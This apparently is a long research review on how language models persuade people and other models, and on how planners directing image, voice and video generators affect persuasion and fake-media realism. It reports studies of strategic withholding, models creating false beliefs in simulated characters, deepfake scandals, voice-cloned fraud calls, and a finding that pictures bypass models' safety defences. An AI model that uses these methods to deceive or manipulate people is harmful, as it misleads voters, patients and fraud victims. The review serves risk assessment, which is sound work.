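Most of the gain in persuasiveness seems to come from length. Content also mattered, because reasoning borrowed from another model made the message less persuasive than no reasoning. But repeating the conclusion was more persuasive than explaining it.

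When the persuader reasoned in private and sent only its argument, success fell by 8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 2.4 for Qwen3-32B, but rose by 1.7 for Hunyuan-7B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that private reasoning may have put conflicting points into the final argument. The private condition is the closest to a reasoning-augmented generator, since people who look at a poster don't see the planner's notes.

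Reasoning also made the audience more stubborn. Models that thought before responding were more likely to keep their correct answer.

These findings may not apply to people, who are unlikely to be convinced by a page of random text. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared language models' judgements of persuasive arguments with human ones and found only slight agreement, between 0.08 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models gave less weight than people did to emotional appeals and more to credibility and surface formatting.

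### Saying less

A planner could also help by leaving things out. Economists study this as Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender decides what to reveal to a rational listener. Suppose 30% of a dealer's used cars are good, and buyers will take a car only if they think it has at least an even chance of being good. If the dealer reveals nothing, no cars sell. If an inspection reveals everything, 30% sell. But if the inspection passes every good car and three in seven of the bad ones, 60% of the cars pass. Half of those are good, so all of them sell, even if the buyers know exactly how the inspection works.

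In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used this theory to build a test in which models tried to shift another model's opinion on a seven-point scale. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did best, gaining 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 over three rounds, compared with 0.06 and 0.62 for GPT-4o. This is weak evidence that reasoning makes models more persuasive, because the two models differ in many other ways.

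The choice of audience mattered about as much. R1's gain of 1.27 points came from persuading Llama 3.1 8B. A model with only 3 billion parameters and no special training in persuasion gained 1.34 when Cheng and You had it persuade Mistral 7B, which is more easily persuaded. Although the theory is about choosing what to reveal, the models' most common strategies included evidence and credibility, much as in the experiments with people.

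### A game that too many facts can lose

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game that players can't win simply by saying more. Theory of mind is the ability to understand other people's behaviour through what they know and want. Planning with it means working out what to say or do to change someone's mind.

In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policies. Each policy affects three things the target may care about, such as the safety of AI or the speed of its development, so there are nine facts about the policies. At first, the target doesn't know four of these facts and prefers a different policy from the one the persuader wants. Revealing two particular facts will change the target's choice to the persuader's policy. But if the persuader reveals everything, the target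 chooses the third policy and the persuader loses. The persuader therefore needs to know what the target already knows and values. In half the games this information was on the screen, and in the other half the persuader had to ask for it.

Moore and colleagues tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and human persuaders on three kinds of target: a bot that responded only to relevant facts, people playing a role with assigned values, and people with their own values.

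| Target | Knowledge and values | o3 succeeded | Human persuaders succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational bot | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| People playing a role | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People playing a role | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | Shown | 94% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 was excellent at choosing facts when it could see what the bot wanted, but no better than chance when it had to find out by asking. It did ask questions, but it revealed about twice as many facts as the human persuaders did, including some that hurt its case.

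That weakness stopped mattering when o3 was persuading people. In the role-playing games with hidden values, o3 averaged fewer than one question per two games and still won half of them. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same messages would have persuaded the rational bot only 2% of the time. People often volunteered what they wanted, and some may have agreed to the persuader's choice when they had nothing to lose by it. In the games where people had their own values, o3 could also try to change what they cared about.

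The samples were small. The 94% comes from 18 games, and in the last experiment the researchers excluded more than half of the games because the target's first choice didn't match their stated values. The differences between o3 and the human persuaders in the two hidden conditions with people could be due to chance.

A planner making a poster can't question the people who will see it, but it can look up information about them or get it from the user. Its task is therefore closer to the games that showed the target's values on the screen, where o3 did best. In the experiments on political persuasion, however, information about the listener barely helped. This may be because the game's rules make the right facts depend on the target, whereas a good argument about taxes may work on most people. Fraud is probably more like the game, because a fake call from a daughter works only on someone who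 has a daughter.

### Arranging what someone sees

A persuader can also change a belief without making any argument. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of beliefs to create in simulated characters. The models could only move characters and objects between rooms or change the objects. To make a character wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, for example, a model could let her see it there, send her out, and then move it to another room. No real people were targets, although 40 people attempted the same tasks for comparison.

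GPT-5 completed about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants. Creating false beliefs was harder than creating true ones for every model and for the people, because creating a false belief requires hiding something.

Two small Claude models completed almost none of the tasks with false beliefs. Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed between a third and a half, and GPT-5 completed 80%. These gaps are much larger than any in the experiments on human opinion. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored far apart even though their version dates differ by only two days. But Slater and colleagues gave no credit for a partly completed list, so the scores may exaggerate the differences in skill.

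This skill depends little on the number of claims, and a planner could use it to decide what a video shows and what it leaves out. The test made the skill easier to use than it would be in real life, because the characters went wherever the model sent them and never looked for themselves.

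## How much do images, voices and video add to persuasion?

To measure what a medium adds, an experiment has to keep the message the same and change only the medium. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) did this with 7,609 Americans and 72 real video clips. Video made people more likely than text did to believe that an event had happened, but only slightly more likely to agree with the message.

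### The same message as a video and as a transcript

Of the 72 clips, 48 were professionally made political ads and 24 were popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. For each clip, people were randomly assigned to watch it, read a transcript or receive nothing. The transcript contained every spoken word and described the important visuals, so viewers and readers got the same information.

The researchers asked about belief and agreement separately. For example, after a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college, they asked whether he had really said this and whether college should be free.

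| Outcome | Advantage of video over transcript, political ads | Advantage of video over transcript, Covid-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share it | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Interest in learning more | 0.01 | 0.01 |

These numbers are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers usually differ. If the answers follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.26 means that a randomly chosen viewer would be more convinced than a randomly chosen reader about 57% of the time. An advantage of 0.08 means about 52%, where 50% would mean no difference. The gap between belief and agreement was consistent across clips, with the largest advantage in agreement for any clip smaller than the smallest advantage in belief.

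Video's small advantage over text in agreement is more substantial relative to the effect of the text itself. Reading an ad's transcript moved agreement by only 0.07 standard deviations compared with receiving nothing, so watching the ad had roughly twice the effect of reading it. For the Covid-19 clips, the transcript alone moved agreement by 0.14 standard deviations. Wittenberg and colleagues estimate that as much as half of video's effect came from something other than the information in it.

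They also point out that a bare transcript is probably less persuasive than a well-written article, so comparing video with a transcript would overstate video's advantage over text. On the other hand, everyone in the experiment had to watch or read what they were given. On a social media feed, a video may attract people who would have scrolled past the text.

### Faces, chatbots and ads

The 2026 experiments in which AI beat elite debaters used only text. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people might be more persuasive when speaking, because rapport may matter more, but they cite two studies as reasons for doubt. One is the comparison of videos and transcripts, and the other is Santoro, Broockman and colleagues' *Listen for a change?* (2025), in which professional canvassers talked with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration in ten-minute video conversations.

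The researchers varied whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant, and whether they listened closely and without judgement. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes durably over a five-week follow-up. Good listening improved people's view of the canvasser but didn't make the story more persuasive. Everyone talked over video, so this experiment can't show whether video persuades better than text. It does suggest that rapport, one of the main things a face and a voice could add, doesn't necessarily change opinions.

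Text from a chatbot can also persuade people more than video does. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with a 30–60 second video of a human advocate in an experiment with 12,988 people. The video raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots by 20.3. Chatbots arguing against a $15 minimum wage moved people by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video ad from an earlier experiment.

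The chatbots and videos differed in more than medium. The chatbots typically wrote 614 words, several times more than anyone can say in a minute, and they could answer objections. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. Raising the immigration video's effect by that much would bring it to between 19 and 20.5 points, about the same as the chatbots' effect. The same calculation for the minimum wage gives only 8 or 9 points, so the ability to reply may not explain the whole gap. But a poster or clip can't reply, so a planner that makes one loses this advantage.

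### Pictures and clips made by AI

*The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) tested whether synthetic video makes a foreign-policy scenario more powerful. Participants got the scenario as an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a plain long text or a short text. The video did about as well as the plain long text and marginally worse than the text with images, although the researchers had expected it to have the largest effect on emotions and policy preferences. All three long versions beat the short one on almost every measure, so detail seems to have mattered more than the medium.

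Students at Utah Valley University asked people how they would vote on a fictional ballot initiative, showed them a real or synthetic video of a speaker discussing it, and then asked again. Opinions changed by similar amounts with either kind of video, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two are equally persuasive. But if they are, a video generator mainly saves a campaign the cost of a speaker and a camera, without making each viewing more persuasive.

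Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *PVP*, had 2,521 Koreans rate 28,454 still images, some generated by DALL·E and some from Google, by how strongly each motivated them to do something. The average rating was 4.65 out of 10. Pictures urging drivers to slow down near pedestrians averaged 8.19, while pictures urging people to do squats averaged 1.70. The study collected only ratings and had no control group, so it doesn't show that anyone changed their behaviour.

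### Fake scandals

Video might matter more when the message reports an event. Someone can believe that Sanders called for free college and still disagree with him, but someone who believes that a politician took a bribe has a reason to think worse of that politician. Experiments with deepfakes (fabricated videos of real people) give this idea mixed support.

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) made fake videos with a professional actor and found them about as credible as fake audio or text. Video deceived 42% of people, audio 44% and text 42%, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video made attitudes toward Senator Elizabeth Warren slightly more negative than the audio and text did, but the difference was not significant.

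Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found a much larger role for video. In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged an innocent politician's reputation and changed voting intentions, but text-only fakes did not. Deepfakes and traditionally edited videos both did this damage.

It isn't clear why these two experiments disagree. The form of the text may matter, because looking like journalism makes a fake news story more credible than a bare description. The choice of scandal may matter too. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes an Irish experiment in which fakes about the politician Simon Harris made people less willing to vote for him, while fakes about another politician, Mary Lou McDonald, had no effect on voting intentions.

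In the same experiment, 6% of people who read a fake story later "remembered" the event, compared with 14% after an audio or video deepfake and 25% after a better deepfake from a paid service. But an audio-only version reduced people's desire to vote for Harris by 31%, compared with 23% for the paid deepfake, even though the paid deepfake created the most false memories.

A fake can do damage without looking real. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, showed 802 people the same politician and false message as a deepfake, a crude edit or a real video with a false context. The deepfake and the crude edit had low credibility but still gave people a false belief, and the deepfake also harmed their view of the politician. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes another experiment with a similar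 result, in which fact-checks didn't fully repair the damage. A misuse test that measures only whether a video looks real would miss some of the harm.

Hameleers (2026) tested false claims on 982 Americans and found that real video taken out of context could be more persuasive than AI-generated images. Image generators have improved a lot since the experiment took place in December 2023, but better images wouldn't necessarily change the result, since the advantage may come from the footage being video.

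### Opinions and events

The medium seems to matter more for convincing people that something happened than for changing their opinions. Suppose someone wants to keep people away from a town clinic's vaccination day. A video of an actor arguing that vaccines are unnecessary would keep most of its persuasive force as a transcript. But a fake video of a patient collapsing after an injection would be harder to doubt than a written description of the same scene, because the video serves as evidence.

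The medium probably matters most when it also identifies the speaker. A father who gets a text asking for bail money has only the sender's word that it comes from his daughter, but a call in a copy of her voice seems to prove it. This is an inference, because the experiments on fake politicians didn't test calls from relatives.

Video's advantage in credibility may also shrink. Wittenberg and colleagues ran their experiments in spring 2021, when far fewer people had seen a convincing synthetic video. In an experiment by Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), a politician filmed in a potential scandal either apologised or falsely called the video a deepfake. People who saw the false denial rated the politician's leadership more highly, partly because they were more likely to think the video was fake. If people learn to doubt all video, real videos will lose credibility too.

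### Fewer claims per minute

A planner that uses a voice may also have to leave out some arguments, because speech can carry fewer claims than text in the same amount of time. In the experiments on text, persuasion rose with the number of claims. Those experiments can be used to estimate how much persuasion is lost by leaving arguments out, but the estimate is an inference rather than an experimental result.

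When Hackenburg and colleagues let the AI write freely, it wrote roughly 1,900 words in a typical 14-minute conversation, or about 50 for each of its 37 claims. A voice assistant that spoke 150 words a minute for half of that time would say 1,050 words and make about 20 claims. Since 4.2 points of persuasion separated 12 claims from 37, a logarithmic curve puts the cost of falling from 37 to 20 at

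4.2 × ln(37/20) / ln(37/12) ≈ 2.3 points.

Video's gain in credibility could roughly offset the loss from saying less. If people's answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, video's advantage of 0.08 to 0.11 standard deviations in agreement is worth 2.4 to 3.3 points, about the size of that loss. Wittenberg and colleagues wouldn't have seen the loss, because their videos and transcripts contained the same words.

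A small experiment suggests that speech can persuade with few words. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 24 people debated an AI with a synthetic voice for four turns, with each clip capped at 30 seconds. The AI could speak for two minutes at most, or about 300 words, as much as the AI in the larger experiments wrote in one reply. It still changed people's minds more than a control conversation did, as did a text version with 32 people. These groups are too small to show which medium worked better. The audio group could also read a transcript, so the experiment didn't test speech alone. A planner could also combine speech and text by putting its facts on the screen while a voice tells a story.

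*Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (Jain and Wang, 2026) analysed 957 debates between university students and an AI. Spoken debates were wordier and more repetitive than typed ones, but students who spoke also explored a wider range of ideas. A planner that writes a script in advance can cut such repetition.

The number of claims doesn't always predict persuasion, either. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to rely on information, its effect fell from 17.1 points to 12.7, while Claude, Gemini and Grok became slightly more persuasive. Claims also seem to matter less for getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that telling the AI to use information about the issue had almost three times the effect of other prompts on support for a petition, but a similar effect on whether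 people signed it. In a second experiment, the same instruction was the least effective at getting signatures. A clinic that wants people to show up, or a scammer who wants a payment, may therefore lose little by using a medium that carries fewer facts.

### When the audience is a model

Experiments with AI audiences show much larger gains from images, but they measure effects on models rather than people. In Qiu, Zhou and colleagues' *MMPersuade* (2025), six models played the person being persuaded in 450 scenarios. In one, Jerry tries to convince Tom to buy coffee from a local shop instead of Starbucks. GPT-4o planned pictures to go with Jerry's arguments, and image generators made them. The model playing Tom received the text alone, the text with a written caption of the picture, or the text with the picture itself.

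The score rewards early and strong agreement. A model that is never convinced scores 0, and otherwise the score is the strength of its agreement, from 0 to 1, divided by the number of the turn on which it first agreed. A model that first agrees on the second turn, at 4 out of 5, scores 0.8/2, or 0.4. For misinformation, the researchers used the probability that the model gave to the false answer instead of its stated agreement. Averaged over the six models, the scores were:

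| Type of persuasion | Text | Text and caption | Text and picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Health, politics and similar topics | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Misinformation | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Pictures raised the score by more than 70% for the first two types and more than doubled it for misinformation. About half of the gain in selling came from the caption, meaning from extra information that words could carry. For misinformation, only about a third did. *Seeing is Believing?*, a revised version of the study, attributes this to pictures bypassing safety defences that text triggers. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers also rewrote the text to fit each picture.

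The gain depended heavily on the model's role. Pictures raised GPT-4o's score by 0.148 when it played a character like Tom, but lowered it by 0.014 when it acted as an assistant told to stick to the user's stated preference. Models don't always favor pictures over words, either. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026), a coherent but false story about a picture of a moving train made almost all the models abandon the visually obvious answer, although most resisted a false story about a kite.

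These results matter for AI agents that shop or read the news for people, but they are a poor guide to how people themselves respond. *Do Vision–Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?* found that models rate too many images as highly persuasive and are bad at telling persuasive images from unpersuasive ones. A critic loop that used such a model to choose the clinic's poster would probably approve many drafts that don't persuade people.

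## What happens when a planner directs a video generator?

Measuring what a planner adds requires changing the planning while keeping the video generator the same. Few studies do this with human viewers. The closest is *CogenPVG* (September 2026), in which people watched persuasive videos from several versions of one system. More planning and reviewing made the videos modestly more persuasive. Parts of the system that made the videos less persuasive when added alone had the opposite effect when combined.

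### From a stance to a finished video

A user gives CogenPVG a topic and a side to take, such as supporting the purchase of a used car. The system then works in four stages:

1. **Argument.** A language model thinks of about three points for its side, runs three web searches for each, and builds an argument from the evidence.
2. **Storyboard.** The model groups its arguments into chapters, each with its own emotion and music, and divides the chapters into shots. It gives each shot a purpose, a scene, a camera movement and some narration.
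3. **Assets.** An image generator draws the first frame of each shot and a video generator animates it. Other generators produce the voice and the music.
4. **Editing.** The model adds a few words of on-screen text and captions that highlight the important phrases, and the system assembles the video.

GPT-5.4 plans the video, and GPT-4o acts as a critic in every stage. The argument critic checks that the evidence is credible and sufficient and that the logic holds. The presentation critics, in the other three stages, check that the video is easy to follow and conveys the intended emotion. This division comes from the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that a message can persuade people through either careful thought or superficial cues such as mood.

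### What viewers thought

The researchers chose 36 messages from Kim and colleagues' collection of persuasive images, which promote everyday behaviour such as not smoking. They argued both for and against each message, which made 72 persuasion goals. They made a video for each goal with CogenPVG, two simpler versions of it and three outside systems.

The 36 human raters, all native Chinese speakers, watched videos in Chinese. They rated their attitude on a five-point scale, and the researchers measured how far it moved toward the video's side. The raters also compared CogenPVG's videos with the others in pairs, judging each pair twice. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.325, where 1 is perfect. *CogenPVG* describes this as typical for subjective tasks, but it means many individual preferences were unstable.

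| System | Average shift in attitude | CogenPVG's video preferred | Other video preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogenPVG | 0.604 | – | – |
| One agent that runs all four stages | 0.444 | 49% | 22% |
| Stripped version, with no argument stage or critics | 0.347 | 54% | 20% |
| VideoGen | 0.257 | 69% | 19% |
| MM-StoryAgent | 0.243 | 64% | 22% |
| Anim-Director | 0.127 | 79% | 9% |

A shift of 0.604 is equivalent to 60% of viewers moving up one step and the rest not moving. It is about 15% of the scale's range, which looks similar to what chatbots achieved in the experiments on text. But unlike those experiments, this one had no control group, and some viewers may have raised their ratings because they could tell what the video was for. That would affect all six systems, so the differences between them are more informative than the 0.604.

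The gaps between CogenPVG and the outside systems are large but hard to interpret, because MM-StoryAgent makes narrated storybooks, Anim-Director makes animations, and VideoGen assembles stock footage. Anim-Director turned the used-car argument into a story and left out the comparison with new cars. Viewers may have missed the argument or just found a cartoon less convincing.

The stripped version is a better comparison because it is a cut-down form of the same system. CogenPVG led it by 0.257 of a step and led the single agent by 0.160. The extra work raised the cost of a video from $0.89 to $2.21 and the production time from 18 minutes to 34.

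The experiment doesn't measure how much worse a generator would do without a planner, because GPT-5.4 wrote the storyboard and narration even for the stripped version. It also doesn't test whether a planned video persuades better than a planned article, because no one read the arguments as plain text. The topics were everyday choices, so the results may not apply to elections or fraud.

### Critics that only helped together

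To find out what the critics contributed, the researchers made videos for 36 of the goals with the argument critic, the presentation critics, both or neither. People and a language model rated the videos from 1 to 5. The last row of the table is a calculation of what the two kinds of critic would have achieved together if their separate effects had added up.

| Critics in use | Persuasiveness, rated by people | Credibility, rated by people | Persuasiveness, rated by a model |
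|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.569 | 2.957 | 4.667 |
| Presentation critics only | 3.417 | 3.060 | 4.750 |
| Argument critic only | 3.167 | 3.135 | 4.676 |
| Both | 3.764 | 3.278 | 4.801 |
| Both, if the effects added up | 3.015 | 3.238 | 4.759 |

Each set of critics made the videos less persuasive to people when it worked alone. The presentation critics lowered the rating by 0.152 and the argument critic lowered it by 0.402, so both together should have lowered it to 3.015. Instead, it rose to 3.764. The interaction effect is

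3.764 − 3.417 − 3.167 + 3.569 ≈ 0.75

A safety tester who tested each set of critics separately would have concluded that neither made the system more persuasive, and would have underestimated the combination's score by three quarters of a point. But the combination scored only 0.195 points higher than the version with no critics. The interaction is large mainly because the critics did so badly alone, so it isn't evidence of a sudden jump.

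*CogenPVG* suggests that stressing either the argument or the presentation interferes with the other. People found videos made with only the argument critic more credible but harder to follow. They found videos made with both sets of critics more credible and easier to follow than those made with none.

The two sets of critics raised credibility by 0.103 and 0.178 separately and by 0.321 together, which is close to the sum. Testing the critics separately would therefore have given a good estimate of their combined effect on credibility but not on persuasiveness, even though the same people rated the same videos.

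The researchers report no standard errors for these ratings, but they can be estimated roughly. The four persuasiveness means are consistent with 72 ratings each, or two per goal. If the ratings were independent with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error would be about 0.24 for the interaction and 0.17 for the gain from using both sets of critics. The interaction would then be about three standard errors from zero, and the gain a little more than one.

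Comparing individual ratings gives slightly more support for the gain. The version with all the critics scored higher than the version with none in 33 of 72 cases, lower in 18 and the same in 21. A split this uneven would happen by chance about one time in 20. The interaction is therefore probably real, but the evidence that having critics helps at all is borderline. Both conclusions are weaker if a few raters with unusual tastes supplied many of the ratings.

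This interaction is also between two sets of critics, not between a planner and a media generator, because GPT-5.4 planned every version and the generators stayed the same.

### Changing the planner or the generator

In a smaller test, the researchers changed only CogenPVG's language model. On 16 goals, videos planned with GPT-5.4 beat those planned with Qwen3-VL-32B by 11 to 4, Gemma-4-31B by 9 to 3, and Kimi-K2.6 by 7 to 4, with the rest tied. All three results favour the stronger planner, but with only 16 goals, none is conclusive on its own.

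Advertising offers clearer comparisons. In *AdProducer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a planner with 9 billion parameters to make ten-second silent ads. Given a short brief, it researches the product on the web, picks reference photos and writes a storyboard of at least three shots, which an unmodified video generator renders. The researchers tested the planner with two generators on 305 briefs, and a language model scored the ads out of 100.

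| Video generator | Brief given directly to the generator | With the planner | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 17.3 | 51.3 | 34.0 |
| Veo 3.1 | 28.0 | 35.9 | 7.9 |

Adding a planner reversed the ranking of the two generators. Veo 3.1 performed better than MiniMax H3 on its own but worse with a planner, so anyone who tested only the generators would have worried about the wrong one. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to Veo following the reference photos less closely. H3 probably also had an advantage because they had trained the planner with it and taught the planner to write in its format.

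Most of the score measures accuracy, with 40% for whether the product looks right and 20% for whether the on-screen text is correct, so it can rise a lot without an ad becoming more convincing. A second model separately rated persuasiveness from 1 to 5. The planner raised that rating from 2.60 to 3.33 with H3, but only from 2.85 to 2.92 with Veo.

Li and colleagues also had 15 people rate ads for eight of the briefs. With H3, the planner raised their stated intention to buy from 2.58 to 3.96 out of 5. That is a big improvement, but H3 had often drawn the wrong product, which ordinary viewers might not have noticed without the official photo the raters were given. Veo without the planner already scored 3.29, so the improvement from using H3 with the planner instead of the best generator available was about half as large.

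Giving H3 a planner wasn't enough to produce the big gain in accuracy. The results below all use H3 as the generator.

| Planner | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 17.3 |
| Untrained, 9 billion parameters, no web search | 18.0 |
| The same, with web search | 23.8 |
| Untrained, 35 billion parameters, with web search | 34.7 |
| Trained to imitate a stronger planner, 9 billion parameters | 48.4 |
| The same, with further training on scores | 51.3 |

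The untrained planners' scores appear to be averages over about 30 briefs instead of all 305, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, the untrained planner without search barely helped, while imitation training on only 3,710 examples more than doubled the score of the same small model with search. A forecaster who tracked only the size of planners or the quality of video generators would have missed this improvement.

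In *Co-Director*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a larger system they built at Google around Veo 3.1. It makes four versions of an ad, each with a creative direction such as explaining what the product does or appealing to the viewer's lifestyle, and keeps the best. Two critic loops revise the story and the first frames. In 50 test scenarios, people rated the ads' marketing appeal at 3.65 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for Veo alone. The system also had separate generators for images, voice and music, so the planner may not account for all of this gain.

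Song and colleagues found another case where parts of a system did much more together than separately. The average score from a model judge rose from 67.2 to 68.2 with the critic loops alone, to 69.4 with the search for a creative direction alone, and to 79.0 with both. The combination added 8.6 points beyond the sum of the separate gains, which is most of the total gain of 11.8. In CogenPVG, the interaction mostly cancelled out the harm that each set of critics did alone, but here it raised the score well above the baseline. It is less clear whether people would have noticed the improvement, because no one repeated this comparison with human raters.

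### Viewers who aren't people

Many of these results depend on a language model acting as the viewer. In *CogenPVG*, Gemini 2.5 Pro played an ordinary viewer with an assigned starting attitude. When it started at 1 (strong disagreement), a single video moved it by 3.27 points on average, past "agree". When it started at 3 (neutral), it moved by 1.59 points. Human viewers moved by 0.604 points on average. It is not known how many of them started at each point, but even the neutral simulated viewer moved more than twice as far as the average person.

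The simulated viewer got the direction right, preferring CogenPVG to all five alternatives, as people did. It was much worse at judging the critics' effects. It gave every version at least 4.6 out of 5 for persuasiveness, which left little room for differences, and its ratings put the interaction at 0.04 instead of 0.75. It also rated the version with all the critics the least memorable of the four, while people rated it the most memorable.

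Song and colleagues' model judge also overstated the improvement compared with human raters. It scored the system's marketing appeal at 82.0 out of 100, against 63.2 for Veo, a gain of 18.8 points. The human ratings, converted to the same scale, rose by only about 6 points. Gemini 3 Pro both guided the system and graded the benchmark, so the system may have partly learned to produce videos that Gemini scores highly.

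Dividing simulated effects by a fixed number wouldn't solve the problem, because models can also underestimate an effect. In Li and colleagues' study, the model judge's scores for intention to buy rose by 0.76 points with H3, while people's scores rose by 1.38. The model scored many more ads than the people did, which may explain some of the difference.

Studies of text have compared simulated and real people more directly. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics before and after they read Reddit comments. Six language models then each simulated every participant, using that person's demographics, personality and starting view.

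Five of the six models showed no clear bias toward either side in the final views. But their views changed more often than people's did, and by smaller amounts. Even the most accurate model missed a person's final view by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale. The models also couldn't predict which comments people would find convincing, and their predictions of final views failed when they had to guess the starting views. Pohl and colleagues gave the models real people's starting views, whereas the starting view of CogenPVG's simulated viewer was a number that didn't come from a real person.

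The choice of model matters too. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* tested models on replies from a Reddit forum where people say whether a reply changed their mind. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller relative of CogenPVG's simulated viewer, accepted about three quarters of the replies that had failed to persuade the original poster. GLM-4.7 rejected most of the replies that had succeeded. The models agreed with each other more than any of them agreed with people, so a consensus among several models isn't much more trustworthy than one model's answer.

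In *MA2P*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) added a planner to five language models that wrote persuasive text. The planner chose a general strategy, such as appealing to authority, and inferred the listener's beliefs and worries before each reply. Success rates rose by 20 to 34 percentage points, including a rise from 45% to 79% for GPT-4o mini. But GPT-4o mini also played the listener and judged whether the persuasion had worked, so the results may be weak evidence of how well planners help models persuade people.

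### Clicks on TikTok

The strongest evidence on behaviour comes from *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested a planner from ByteDance on real ads in TikTok's advertising system. The planner, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, looks at a product and the advertiser's existing footage. It decides whether to edit the footage, remix it or generate new video, and writes detailed instructions for the generators and editing tools.

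The researchers ran two live comparisons. They first compared the planner with the previous system, in which people set most of the options by hand. They then retrained the planner on data about which of its ads received the most clicks, and compared it with the earlier version.

| Change | Clicks per view | Conversions per click |
|---|---|---|
| Previous system replaced by the planner | +3.48% | +2.30% |
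| Planner retrained on real responses | +2.72% | +2.63% |

A conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase. The percentages are relative, so if 1,000 out of 100,000 viewers clicked before, about 1,035 would click after the first change. Multiplying the two columns gives about 5.9% more conversions per view from the first change and 5.4% more from the second. Bu and colleagues report no margins of error.

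Adding the planner therefore helped about as much as the next round of training. If coupling had caused a sudden jump, the first gain should have been much larger than the second. But the previous system was not a bare generator, and the advertisers' own footage may already have contained good arguments. A planner could make more of a difference for someone who starts with nothing.

The retraining required a very large audience. Bu and colleagues showed viewers groups of 12 ads for the same product and used an ad only after it had been shown at least 1,000 times. From a month of this data, they built a million pairs of ads and trained a model to predict which ad in each pair would get more clicks. The model was right 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

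They also trained a critic on experts' judgements of quality, such as whether an ad was coherent and attractive. It matched the human judgements 69.5% of the time, but picked the ad with more clicks only 53.3% of the time. A critic loop based on expert taste would therefore make better-looking ads without getting many more clicks.

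## Does planning make fabricated media harder to recognise?

People and software often fail to recognise fakes from the newest image generators, but it isn't clear how much of this comes from planning. A direct test would measure how well people and detectors distinguish one generator's images from real photographs, with its planner on and with it off. The closest studies compare separate generators, which differ in their renderers as well as their language understanding. Most cover only still images.

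### What a planner can repair

Suppose someone wants to fake a photo of a notice on the town clinic's door saying that vaccination day is cancelled. A generator that doesn't plan might misspell the notice, invent a logo and draw a door that looks nothing like the clinic's. In a second picture from across the street, the door might be a different colour.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, review features of current products that can remove the errors that make fabricated images recognisable. Legible text makes fake notices, receipts and screenshots possible. Reference images keep a person or place consistent across several pictures, and Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to 14 of them. Web search supplies correct landmarks, weather and logos, and repeated editing lets a user fix one flaw without changing the rest of the image.

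Only some of this is planning. The planner chooses the wording, looks up the door and compares the pictures, while the renderer draws the letters and preserves the faces. Planning matters here because people sometimes expose a fake by checking its facts. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) gives an example from X, where a volunteer fact-checker compared an AI-generated image with satellite imagery and found that the building didn't match the stated location, an error that a planner with image search could avoid.

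Wu and colleagues warn that correct details can make a false event more believable, and that several matching pictures are weak evidence if they all come from the same references. They infer these risks from companies' descriptions of their products, not from measurements of how often people are fooled.

### Generators that understand more

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, CVPR 2026) compared two diffusion models, both versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, with five generators built on multimodal language models, which handle both text and images: Bagel, Janus, Janus Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U. The experiment had no separate planning stage, so it tested language understanding more than planning.

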